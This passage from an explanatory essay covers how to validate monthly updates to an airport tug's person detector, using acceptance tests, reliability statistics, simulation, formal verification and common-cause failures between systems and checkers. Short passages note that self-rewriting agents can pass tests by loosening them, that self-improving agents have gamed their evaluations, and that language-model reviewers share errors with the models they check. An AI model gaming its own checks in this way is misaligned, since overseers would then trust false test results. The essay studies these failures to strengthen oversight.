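where D is the data and a(D) is the model that the algorithm produces from them. With δ at 5%, the algorithm must have at most a 5% chance of returning a model that breaks the limit. For the tug, g could be the increase in the rate of missed people minus the non-inferiority margin.

Applied to a monthly update, the procedure has four steps:

1. Split the labelled data into two parts.
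2. Use one part to choose a single candidate that should perform well and is likely to pass the test.
3. Use the other part to calculate an upper confidence bound on g, which is the worst value that is still plausible given the data.
4. Accept the candidate if the bound is zero or less. Otherwise return "No Solution Found" and keep the old version.

The test is fair because the second part of the data was not used to choose the candidate. If the candidate fails, Thomas and colleagues' algorithm only returns "No Solution Found", and the designer decides what happens next. An earlier version of the paper, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2017), includes the option of returning to the existing solution.

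Suppose the operator has 10,000 fresh scenes and uses 4,000 to choose a candidate and 6,000 to test it. The project's tutorial, UMass' *Safety Test*, uses the same 40/60 split but calls it arbitrary. On the 6,000 test scenes, the candidate repairs 60 errors and adds 42, so the error rate falls by 0.3 percentage points. Student's t-test gives an upper 95% bound on the change in error rate, which is still a fall of about 0.02 points. With a margin of 0.5 points, the candidate passes.

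The answer depends heavily on the method. Hoeffding's inequality is more cautious and needs no assumption about how the average varies from sample to sample. For the same results, it gives an upper bound of about 2.9 points of added error, so the candidate fails. With the same rates of repairs and flips, the candidate would need to be tested on about 94,000 scenes to pass. The t-test needs far less data, but it assumes that the average is normally distributed, as UMass' *Coding Environment Setup* states. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such assumptions "quasi-Seldonian" because their guarantees are only approximate.

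Thomas and colleagues tested a Seldonian algorithm on a simulated treatment for type 1 diabetes. The algorithm adjusted the rule for how much insulin a person injects before a meal, and it had to avoid making dangerously low blood sugar more common. A standard algorithm that only penalized low blood sugar in its objective often proposed rules that made it more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did in 200 trials, and it found improvements after one to five months of data. They present this as a proof of principle and warn against using the resulting rules on patients. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applied the same framework to language models, with a limit on harmful answers.

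### When the guarantee fails

The most serious threat to the guarantee is a changed environment, because the confidence bound applies only to the conditions in which the operator collected the test data. If the tugs recorded their scenes in a dry September and the new release runs in a snowy December, the 5% limit is no longer guaranteed. The same is true when an airport brings in new vehicles or the operator sends tugs to a new site.

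The test scenes also have to be independent of one another. Six thousand images from 60 drives contain much less information than 6,000 images from separate drives, because neighbouring images show nearly the same thing. Treating images from the same drive as independent makes the bound look much tighter than it is. Splitting the images at random would also put near-copies of the test scenes into the data used to choose the candidate. The operator should therefore keep all images from a drive in the same part of the split and calculate the bound from differences between drives.

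Retries weaken the guarantee as well. If a candidate fails and the program trains another and tests it on the same 6,000 scenes, the test again becomes less reliable with reuse. Even with fresh data each time, the 5% applies to one update, so the chance of at least one bad release still grows over 20 updates. The chance of error also grows with separate limits for several hazards. If each of ten limits has a 5% chance of error, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 50%, so the operator would have to set each chance at 0.5% to keep the total at 5%.

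The rule also covers only behaviour that someone has thought to measure, a limit that Thomas and colleagues acknowledge in their framework. If g measures average errors, the nine missed workers could go unnoticed, as they did in the comparison of averages.

Finally, an old version that was once safe may no longer be safe to keep. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem using language models that repeatedly rewrote small programs for checking permissions. Some of the rewritten programs saved time by reusing an earlier permission. This worked until the researchers introduced a rule that let someone else withdraw the permission without the program detecting it. In 22 of 48 runs, selecting programs by their old test scores kept an unsafe one in use, although a correct one was available every time. When the researchers updated the scores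 with current tests, all 48 runs ended with a program that passed those tests, though separate tests showed that 3 of these programs were unsafe.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues started with unsafe programs and asked two language models for repairs. In 14 cases, the current program and both proposed repairs failed the current tests, so those tests were not enough to restore safety. Keeping the current program after rejecting the repairs left an unsafe program running in all 14 cases, whereas returning to the original, which was still correct, restored safety each time.

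A tug operator should therefore run each month's tests on both the old detector and the new one. Snow or a new type of loader could make both fail, so the acceptance rule has to include an option besides keeping the old version or installing the new one, such as slowing the tugs or taking them out of service until a release passes.

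## Showing that rare failures stay rare

A test set can show that a new detector misses one more worker in every hundred scenes. Serious accidents should be much rarer, perhaps one in millions of hours, and no operator can label enough scenes to measure a rate that low. The evidence has to come instead from long periods without a failure, the record of earlier releases, simulation and mathematical proof.

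### How much a clean record proves

Reliability engineers call each occasion on which a system has to act a demand. For the tug, a demand might be a person stepping into its path. Suppose the system fails on each demand with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it handles n demands in a row without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To see how high p could still be after such a run, engineers look for the value at which the run would have had only a 5% chance:

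(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After n demands without a failure, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the system fails on at most about 3 in n demands. The 95% means that a system with a higher failure rate than this would have at most a 5% chance of completing all n demands without a failure. To claim at most one failure in 10,000 demands, engineers need about 30,000 failure-free demands for 95% confidence, or about 46,000 for 99%. Similarly, 120 error-free scenes of crouching workers would still have been consistent with an error rate as high as 2.5% (3/120).

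The rule also applies to hours of operation. Supporting a claim of one failure in a billion hours takes three billion hours without a failure. The fleet of 1,000 tugs logs 300,000 hours a month, so it would need more than 800 years.

| Claim at 95% confidence | Clean hours needed | Time for 1,000 tugs to log them |
|---|---|---|
| One failure in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 1 month |
| One in 1 million hours | 3 million | 10 months |
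| One in 10 million hours | 30 million | 100 months |
| One in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | about 830 years |

Only the first claim can be shown before the next release replaces this one, and it is weaker than it sounds, because at one accident in 100,000 hours the fleet would have three accidents a month. With 95% confidence, a period of n hours without a failure rules out only failure rates above about 3/n, which would have caused three or more failures on average in that period. If one failure occurs, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

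The rule also assumes that the demands resemble those the system will meet in service, that the chance of failure stays the same, and that somebody notices every failure. If a tug fails to detect a worker who then jumps clear, there may be no record of it. The tests must be independent as well, and a thousand tugs working on the same wet evening are not a thousand independent tests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines whether assuming independence makes reliability claims too optimistic.

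In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA calculated how long it would take to test aircraft systems against such limits. Their example was a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. Engineers testing 10 copies would wait an average of about 114,000 years for the first failure, and those testing 10,000 copies would still wait 114 years.

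Faster testing helps only if the system receives inputs rarely. Assuming each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculated an average wait of 1.3 years for a system that receives one input a day. For one that receives ten inputs a second, as a flight-control system might, the wait is 1.14 million years. They add that slower systems usually take longer to process each input, and that testers need time to check each answer.

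A history of successful repairs does not solve the problem. Reliability growth models predict a program's failure rate from how that rate fell as engineers removed earlier bugs. Butler and Finelli fitted such a trend to an experimental program that had failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

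Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, came to a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which start from a prior belief and update it with evidence. They found that, for an observer with no prior opinion about a program that has run for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After one month without a failure, the tug operator could therefore expect only a 1 in 2 chance of a second such month, and a 1 in 13 chance of twelve more.

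These forecasts assume that the software stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount, so engineers can regain confidence only by running the repaired program for a long time without seeing a failure caused by the repair. If a system updates monthly, they face this problem again every month.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) objected to readers who took their earlier paper as setting a fixed limit on what anyone can show. They explain that the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. They also found that some requirements had become stricter without matching progress in validation. The requirement for the protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor was at most one failure in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than for an earlier reactor, Sizewell B.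 By the rule above, supporting that claim by testing alone would take three billion demands without a failure.

IEC 61508 is a general standard for safety-related electronic systems. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at its strictest safety level, but also notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

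### What the new version may inherit from the old

If every release had to build its safety record from scratch, the tug operator could never use a month's driving to claim a failure rate below one in 100,000 hours. After a year without failures, the operator would want to count all 3.6 million hours, even though the tugs used twelve different detectors in that time.

According to *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* by Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), IEC 61508 accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions, so a record from before an update would not count. They consider this too strict. They argue that small changes can greatly reduce reliability but rarely do, so the old record remains relevant, though it is hard to quantify how relevant.

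Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, propose a way to quantify confidence in a replacement system's reliability. They consider an old system, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown system, and a replacement that does the same job in the same place. The assessor first states a belief about the old system, for example 99% confidence that it fails on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands. They also state a confidence, c, that the new system fails no more often than the old one.

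A standard Bayesian calculation would require much more from the assessor, namely a probability for every possible combination of the two failure rates. Littlewood and colleagues instead consider every set of probabilities that fits the assessor's stated beliefs and use the one that gives the most pessimistic forecast for the new system. They call this conservative Bayesian inference.

Before any tests, with the beliefs above and c at 90%, the worst-case forecast is that the new system will fail on 11% of demands, because the remaining doubt allows for a system that always fails. Tests without failures soon rule out such a system. The table gives the worst-case expected number of failures per 10,000 demands. Every row assumes 99% confidence that the old system fails on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands.

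| Other beliefs before testing | After 10 clean tests | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% confident that the new system is no worse | 51 | 10.4 | 10 |
| 99% confident that the new system is no worse | 17 | 10.1 | 10 |
| 90% confident that it is no worse, and 50% confident that the old one never fails | 47 | 3.6 | 0.37 |
| 99% confident that it is no worse, and 50% confident that the old one never fails | 12 | 2.8 | 0.29 |

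In the first two rows, the forecast never falls below 10 failures per 10,000 demands, however many tests the new system passes, because 1 in 1,000 is the limit the assessor claimed for the old system. Under the stated beliefs, the old system could be exactly at that limit and the new one exactly as good, and no finite number of clean tests can rule this out. In the last two rows, the old system may be perfect, so the new one may be too, and each clean test makes this more likely.

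One can plausibly believe that a short, simple program is perfect, but not a detector that gets 150 scenes in 10,000 wrong. The tug operator would need the paper's other solution, which uses the old system's record to give a probability for each possible failure rate. Doubt about the improvement then limits how low the forecast failure rate can go. In one example, the old system fails on an average of 1 in 1,000 demands. With 90% confidence in the improvement, the forecast can't get better than about 1 in 9,500, but with 99% confidence it can approach 1 in 99,000.

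A little doubt about the improvement can therefore greatly increase the testing needed. In a similar example, 100,000 tests without a failure, combined with 90% confidence in the improvement, support a forecast failure rate of about 1 in 8,800. The simple formula, which ignores the old system, needs about 40,000 tests to support the same figure at 99% confidence. If the assessor is certain of the improvement, 100,000 tests support a rate of about 1 in 38,000, for which the simple formula needs 175,000. The comparison is rough because the first method gives a worst-case average and the simple formula gives a confidence limit. Even so, the old system's record reduces the testing needed only when the case for improvement is very strong.

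Littlewood and colleagues also warn against a shortcut that looks cautious. Someone who is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one might assume it is just as reliable, then update that belief with new tests. In the last example, this would give a forecast of about 1 in 112,000 after 100,000 clean tests, nearly three times as good as the worst case. The shortcut overlooks the possibility that the old system was bad and the new one is only mediocre. Clean tests quickly rule out a bad system, but a mediocre one can pass many of them and still fail too often in service.

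#### When the belief in improvement is wrong

Suppose the old detector failed on 1 in 10,000 demands and the operator is sure the new one is no worse, but it actually fails on 1 in 1,000. The new detector still has a 37% chance of handling 1,000 demands without a failure, and the operator would probably take that clean run as confirmation. In Littlewood and colleagues' worst-case calculations, clean tests never reduce confidence in the improvement, so a lucky run strengthens the operator's false belief. Ten thousand tests would almost certainly expose the bad detector, but the operator relied on the old detector's record to avoid running that many.

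The value of c therefore needs good evidence. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case where anyone had quantified it. For a bug fix, they suggest 50% as a cautious value, because programmers repair software more often than they make it worse. Salako and colleagues see a stronger case when engineers keep the old system and add an independent safety monitor, since the new system should then fail only on demands where the old one would also have failed. That argument does not apply to retraining, because retraining produces negative flips.

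The operator could instead use the record of earlier updates. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) put the chance that it will succeed again at (n + 1)/(n + 2) for someone with no prior opinion of the method. After twelve updates that were all no worse than their predecessors, the chance is 13/14, or about 93%, for the next one, but only about 57% that the next ten will all be no worse. And the operator seldom knows whether an earlier update was no worse at avoiding rare accidents, because there were too few accidents to compare the versions.

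A change of surroundings can also call a system's failure record into question. The designers of the Ariane 5 rocket reused a navigation unit from Ariane 4, and Littlewood and colleagues cite this as a case where people wrongly believed that the new environment would be no more demanding. If the operator sends tugs from a dry airport to a snowy one, it can't simply assume that the detector's record still holds, even if the detector hasn't changed.

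*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how failure-free operation of conventional software can support progressively longer forecasts. If rigorous development gives engineers 95% confidence that a program contains no dangerous faults, n hours without failure can support a forecast of another 10n. Ten thousand hours of testing might then cover the first year's 100,000 hours in service, and a failure-free first year would support a longer forecast for a larger fleet. By the same reasoning, one month without failure in the tug fleet would cover the next ten. But Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that this method works for learned systems, because engineers can't understand their inner workings well enough to justify the initial confidence. The tug operator also replaces the detector long before the ten months are over.

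### Replay, simulation and silent running

Since a new release has no driving record of its own, the operator can try to give it experience before it controls a tug.

The cheapest way to check that rare failures stay rare is to replay recordings from earlier drives to the new detector. A thousand computers replaying them at normal speed would get through a month of the fleet's driving in 12.5 days. Nobody could label that much material, so a program would compare the old and new detectors' outputs and people would examine the disagreements. This finds many more rare negative flips than a test set can. It won't find a worker whom both detectors miss, and recordings that the operator used in training don't count as new experience.

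A recording also doesn't change in response to the new detector. If the new release would have braked ten seconds into a drive, the recording still shows the tug moving on, so the later images come from positions the tug would not have reached. Replay can therefore test what the detector picks up in the recorded images, but not how the whole drive would have gone.

Simulation removes this restriction, because the simulated tug slows down when the new software brakes, and its surroundings change accordingly. Testers can also create situations that are rare or would be dangerous to stage, such as a worker slipping on ice in front of a loaded tug. They can run 30,000 of them overnight if they have enough computers.

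Salako and colleagues explain when an unusually hard test can support a claim about ordinary operation. Suppose 1% of the tug's real demands occur at night in rain, and the detector fails on 1 in 1,000 of those and 1 in 100,000 of the rest. Overall, it fails on about 1 in 50,000 real demands. If testers make half the simulated demands night-time rain, it fails on about 1 in 2,000, so a test with no failures is stronger evidence than the same number of ordinary demands with no failures. The argument holds only if testers have correctly identified which conditions are hard, and if each condition is as hard in the simulator as in reality.

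That second requirement is hard to check. A simulated image may lack the reflections or dirt that affect a real camera, and simulated workers move the way a programmer expected them to. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that cheap computing had made very extensive testing feasible, but that confidence was then limited by doubts about the test equipment and the program that checks the results. Suppose the simulator leaves out a type of situation that makes up 1 in 1,000 real demands, and the new detector always fails in it. The detector would fail on at least 1 in 1,000 real demands on average, even if it had passed a billion simulated ones.

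In silent running, also called shadow mode, each tug runs the new release beside the old one. Both receive the same live sensor readings, but only the old release controls the tug, and a program records what the new one would have done. The operator sees how the new release performs in current weather, with dirty lenses and on the tug's own processors. The test should also reveal whether the new release is too slow or delays the old one by competing for processor time.

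Running the new detector silently for a month would provide 300,000 hours of data without letting it control a tug. If it missed nobody, the operator could claim a rate of missed people below one in 100,000 hours. But the operator would need another way to find the people who were there, such as fixed cameras or human reviewers, because comparing the two releases would not reveal anyone both missed. The test would also delay the update by a month, during which the airport may change.

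Silent running can't show how other people would react to the new behaviour. If the old release stops five metres from a person and the new one stops at three, workers still see tugs stop at five metres throughout the silent month. Once the new release takes over, some workers may step back suddenly, and drivers who used to pass through the gap may brake or cut in. A simulator can include guesses about these reactions, but only driving with the new release can confirm them, which is one reason to begin with a few vehicles in a staged release.

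### Proving limits on a network's output

Even a billion tests cover only some of a system's possible inputs. Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a system meets a stated requirement for every input in a given set. Abeywickrama and colleagues, who used it on a robot's safety controller, write that, unlike testing and simulation, it examines every behaviour that a mathematical model of the system can reach.

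For a neural network, the requirement usually covers a region of inputs. An engineer might take one image of a worker and allow every pixel to become up to 1% brighter or darker. That region contains far too many images to test one by one, so the verifier, a program that searches for a proof, has to show that the detector's score for "person" stays above its threshold for all of them.

One common approach is to calculate the range of values each neuron can produce, layer by layer. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results, and many networks then replace any negative total with zero, a step called a ReLU. Suppose a neuron calculates 3a − 2b + 1, where a and b both lie between 0 and 1. Its result must lie between −1 and 4, or between 0 and 4 after the ReLU. The verifier uses that range to calculate the ranges in the next layer, and continues until it has a range for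 the final score. If the lowest value in that range is above the threshold, the proof is complete.

If the lowest value is below the threshold, there may be a real failure, or the ranges may be too wide because the calculation ignores connections between neurons. For example, if two neurons both output the same value a, which lies between 0 and 1, the difference between them is always zero, but their separate ranges allow anything from −1 to 1. The verifier can split the region in two, with a below 0.5 in one half and above it in the other. In each half, the calculated difference lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Repeated splitting produces a tree of smaller cases.

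Proving a property of a neural network can take an enormous amount of work. Each ReLU neuron either passes its input on or outputs zero, so a small network of 300 such neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of these states, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. A verifier can rule out most of them in large groups, but the difficulty tends to grow quickly with network size, and a camera-based detector may have millions of neurons. Repeating a long proof every month would be wasteful if the new network is close to the old one.

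### Reusing a proof after an update

Differential verification avoids some of this work by placing limits on how much the outputs of two networks can differ. Suppose a neuron multiplied an input between 0 and 10 by 2 in the old network, and retraining changed that weight to 2.1. The old output lies between 0 and 20 and the new one between 0 and 21. Comparing only those ranges would allow a difference anywhere from −20 to 21. Subtracting the weights first shows that the new output is higher by 0.1 times the input, which is at most 1. ReluDiff and its successors track these differences through both networks layer by layer.

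If an earlier proof showed that the old detector's score for a worker was always at least 4 points above the threshold, and the new detector's score never differs from the old one by more than 1 point in the region the proof covers, then the new score is always at least 3 points above the threshold there. The operator doesn't have to prove the original property again for the new detector.

Checking that a new detector's outputs stay close to the old one's works best when an update should hardly change them, for example when engineers round the weights to make the detector faster. The check is less useful after retraining on a new type of loader, because the detector is supposed to respond differently. A new detector that stays close to the old one is also likely to keep most of the old one's mistakes.

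Incremental verification, which Ugare and others proposed in 2023, reuses the search from an earlier proof. Suppose the old proof divided the region into 500 final cases. If every split produced two parts, the verifier made 499 splits and checked 999 cases, 499 of which failed only because their ranges were too wide. For the updated network, the verifier can start with the 500 cases that worked. If they all work again, it saves about half the checks. If some fail, it splits those further or finds a real violation. The proof still covers the whole region because the 500 cases together make up the region whatever the weights are.

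The saving depends on how similar the two networks are. Heavy retraining can make the old splits useless, and starting afresh may then be better. *Provably Safe Model Updates* avoids this problem by restricting retraining to a safe region of weights, where the old proof still applies.

Size remains a serious obstacle for all three methods. Zheng and colleagues wrote in 2026 that formal verification still faces severe problems of scale and specification when engineers apply it directly to large general-purpose models and other open-ended networks. They recommend focusing proofs on components and interfaces whose correct behavior can be specified precisely.

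A faster computer would not help engineers specify what to prove. Zheng and colleagues point out that safety requirements concern objects, distances and movement, whereas a network receives pixels. Nobody has a formula for every image that contains a crouching worker, so engineers prove properties of small regions around images they already have. A worwho moves from one knee to the other changes thousands of pixels by far more than 1%, which takes the image outside the region. Proofs for 10,000 recorded images would show that the detector is stable around those images, but would not give its failure rate at an airport.

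Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that proofs can also be wrong, because both people and proof-producing software make mistakes, and that an incorrect proof leaves engineers knowing nothing about the true failure rate. Even a correct proof applies to a mathematical description, which may differ from the product. For example, a verifier might assume exact arithmetic while the tug's processor rounds every result. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini added that formal verification tools had improved, but that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

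Engineers can state the requirements for some other parts of the tug much more precisely. For example, they might prove that the braking software sends a stop command within a tenth of a second whenever the detector reports a person less than 20 metres ahead. That proof remains valid after every retraining as long as the detector's interface and the braking software stay the same. It doesn't cover people the detector fails to report, so the operator still needs statistical evidence about how often the detector misses someone.

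## Why a system that checks itself misses its own errors

Statistical evidence about missed people is only as reliable as the checker that counts the misses. If a detector misses one person in 100 and a checker overlooks one in 100 of those misses, only one person in 10,000 should go unnoticed by both. As with aircraft parts, that calculation holds only if the two fail independently. A checker that shares something with the system tends to fail on the same occasions. Engineers call this common-cause failure. In the worst case, the checker overlooks every miss, and the tug is no safer than it would be without one.

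### A shared mistake in the specification

A checker compares a system's behavior with a specification, so a mistake in the specification can affect both the system and the checker. If the tug's specification leaves out tow bars lying on the ground, the operator won't train the detector to report them, and the test program won't count a missed tow bar as an error.

A mistake of this kind crashed millions of computers in July 2024. The security company CrowdStrike sends frequent updates to Falcon, a program that looks for signs of attack on its customers' computers. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes the update that caused the crashes as a set of rules for recognising suspicious behaviour, separate from Falcon's machine-learning models.

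In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a new type of rule to Falcon. The type's definition listed 21 inputs, but Falcon's code supplied only 20. Before each release, a program called the validator checked new rules against the definition, so it accepted rules that needed the missing 21st input.

The mismatch survived several rounds of testing because every test rule, including all 12 automated test cases, had a wildcard in the 21st position. A wildcard accepts any value, so Falcon never had to read a value there. The first rules that CrowdStrike sent to customers had the same wildcard and worked, which must have made the new type look sound. On 19 July the company sent out two more rules, one of which required a particular value in the 21st position. To check that value, Falcon tried to read past the end of its list of inputs. Because this part of Falcon runs in the core of Windows, the error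 crashed the whole computer.

The crashes affected about 8.5 million devices by Microsoft's estimate, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, and disrupted hospitals and airlines. CrowdStrike then changed its tools to check that the code supplies as many inputs as the definition lists, and Falcon to check that an input exists before reading it. Its tests now include a non-wildcard rule for every input. The company also began releasing new rules in stages, gave customers more control over when to install them, and hired two outside firms to review the code.

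Another change was to run every new set of rules in the part of Falcon that applies them. The validator had only compared the rules with a description of Falcon, and the description was wrong. A tug operator would make the same mistake by checking a new detector only against a document listing the tug's camera settings, without running it on a tug.

### Shared labels and shared code

Even with a correct specification, a checker can repeat the system's mistakes if both rely on data with the same errors. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 people in the tug's test set wear dark rain capes, and the program that labels the recordings misses all 30. A detector trained on labels from the same program will probably miss people in capes too. If it misses those 30 and finds everyone else, the test will record that it found all 970 labelled people with no false alarms. A better detector that finds all 1,000 will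 appear to have raised 30 false alarms, so a rule that automatically selects the detector with the better test results would choose the worse one.

Bloomfield and Rushby point out that machine learning needs so much data that another AI system often labels it, and they do not consider such data high quality. They also describe designs for self-driving cars in which a second system checks every action that the first one plans. If both systems use the same computed picture of the surroundings and a pedestrian is missing from it, neither system will detect the pedestrian, and avoiding a collision then depends on a separate emergency brake. *Towards Safe World Models* gives a similar warning about models that both predict what will happen and score the result.

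An update can also change the system and its checker together. For example, a monitor on the tug might compare each person's position according to the camera with their position according to the laser scanner, and stop the tug if the two differ by more than 20 centimetres. Both calculations use the same code to convert sensor readings into distances from the tug. If an update introduces an error in that code that shifts everything half a metre to the left, the two positions still agree and the monitor does not stop the tug, although it would have caught a shift of that size in the camera alone.

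An agent that rewrites its own code can also change the tests. If its new route planner takes too long to respond, the agent could pass the test by fixing the planner or by raising the test's time limit.

### A check that stops without anyone noticing

Sometimes a fault disables the check itself. Suppose the tug operator's test program runs out of memory after 300 of its 10,000 scenes. The installation program finds no reported failures and installs the release. It should have required all 10,000 results, because a test that stops early may also report no failures.

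The same can happen while a tug is driving. If its camera freezes on a picture of an empty lane, the detector will correctly find no people in the picture, and so will a monitor that uses the same picture. A monitor that has stopped working also looks much like one that has found no problems. If serious hazards are rare, months may pass before the tug needs the monitor and someone discovers the fault.

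### Trying candidates until one passes

Fresh test data largely solve the problem of lucky candidates passing a reused test set, but they don't help when the test has a permanent gap. For example, the operator's simulator might show every worker in a reflective vest. A program trains 200 candidate detectors and keeps the one that scores highest in the simulator. Some candidates may have learned to recognise people, while others respond mainly to vests, and a vest detector could easily be the one it keeps. New simulated scenes would not expose the error, because every worker in them also wears a vest. Training more candidates raises the chance that one scores well because of the gap.

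A planner that searches for the best action can have the same problem. *Towards Safe World Models* reports that such searches can favour actions whose results a model predicts too optimistically. If the tug compares 1,000 possible routes, the one with the best forecast may rank first because of an error in the forecast. Experimental self-improving agents have also raised their scores by gaming their own evaluations instead of getting better at the task.

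Checkers also tend to repeat their mistakes when they judge several attempts at the same problem. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) measured this on a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, that gave eight answers to each mathematics question. An automatic checker marked the answers, and its errors on answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.53, where 0 would mean no connection and 1 would mean that it was always right or wrong on all eight together. Statisticians use a formula to convert k results with a correlation of ρ into an equivalent number of independent results:

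k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) ≈ 1.7

The eight answers therefore gave less information about the checker's errors than two independent answers would have. The correlation was highest for answers that the checker had to interpret, such as fractions and square roots, and close to zero for those where it only had to ignore formatting differences. Similarly, an agent that runs eight versions of a route planner through the same flawed test may get eight results with the same error.

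### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Engineers can try to remove all these connections by having a separate team build the checker with its own data and code. The two programs may still fail on the same inputs, because some are hard for any program. For example, a worker crouching in the rain at night is hard to see with almost any camera.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the effect mathematically. They imagined a large population of programmers who each write a program to the same specification. For any input x, θ(x) is the share of those programs that would fail on it, so θ measures how hard the input is. If two programs come from this population at random, each fails on x with probability θ(x), and both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that the programs meet in use gives

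P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E means the average and Var(θ) is the variance, a measure of how much difficulty differs between inputs. The first term on the right is the answer for independent failures. Variance can't be negative, so on average two separately written programs fail together at least as often as independent ones would.

Suppose a tenth of the tug's scenes are hard, and the detector and the checker each fail on 10% of those and never on the others. Each then fails on 1% of all scenes. If their failures were independent, both would fail on one scene in 10,000. In fact they both fail on 10% × 10% of a tenth of the scenes, which is one in 1,000. The formula gives the same result:

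0.01² + 0.0009 = 0.001

The checker therefore performs better in its own tests than it does on the tug when the detector fails. It is right on 99% of all scenes, but the detector fails only on hard scenes, and the checker is wrong on 10% of those.

Eckhardt and Lee show that programs fail independently only if every input is equally hard, which they consider unlikely in most applications. A low failure rate does not show independence, since two excellent programs may fail only on the same few inputs. Their formula describes an average over many pairs, so a particular pair can fail together less often. One program might fail only in fog and the other only in snow. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends the model to programs developed by different methods and finds that using different methods makes simultaneous failures less likely.

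The same mathematics applies when several programs vote. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's invented examples, an average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and 10% of programs fail on the hardest inputs. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote of five would fail on fewer than one input in a billion, but with the example's uneven difficulty, reaching that rate takes 17 programs.

Voting can also make errors more likely. If 60% of all programs get an input wrong, a program picked at random has a 60% chance of being wrong on it, but the majority of 21 programs picked at random has about an 83% chance. A tug operator who took the majority result of 21 detectors on whether a dark shape was a person could be less likely to get the right answer than with one detector.

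### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students at two American universities to write the same program without discussing it with one another. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson had corrected the specification based on an earlier experiment, and they accepted only programs that passed 200 randomly generated tests.

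They then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases. Each case required 241 results, and a program failed a case if any result differed from that of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and even the worst failed fewer than 1% of the cases.

If the programs had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases. They did so in 1,255, about ten times as many. In two of those cases, eight programs failed. Knight and Leveson calculated a test statistic of 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

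Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but failed in borderline cases because of rounding. When checking whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one student looked for an angle of zero and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a straight line. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson did not think that the specification had caused these mistakes. Students at both universities made the shared mistakes, and so did the student with the most experience of this type of software.

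Knight and Leveson acknowledge that their experiment has limits. It involved one problem and fairly short programs, the longest with 1,004 lines, and most of the students had worked as programmers for less than a year. Still, it shows that nobody can assume two programs fail independently, and multiply their failure rates together, just because different people wrote them. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that there is also no practical way to confirm independence for a particular pair, for the same reason that testing can't confirm extremely low failure rates. The result does not show that a second program is useless, and Knight and Leveson suggest that using more versions might still achieve the required reliability.

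The finding also matters for automatic testing. Knight and Leveson report a common argument for writing two versions, that testers could run both on huge numbers of cases and treat agreement as proof that the answer was right. The tug operator relies on the same idea when it replays recordings to two detectors and examines only their disagreements.

### Language models that check language models

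An agent that rewrites the tug's route planner would probably use a large language model, and the easiest reviewer to add is another language model. Several groups have measured how often two language models make the same mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and of 349 models to another 12,032. For each pair of models, they looked only at the questions both had answered incorrectly, because two accurate models agree on most questions by being right. In the first set, the two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. In the second set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Part of the difference may come from wrong answers that are especially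 tempting, but a reviewer that chooses the same tempting answer as the model it is checking still won't catch the error.

Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

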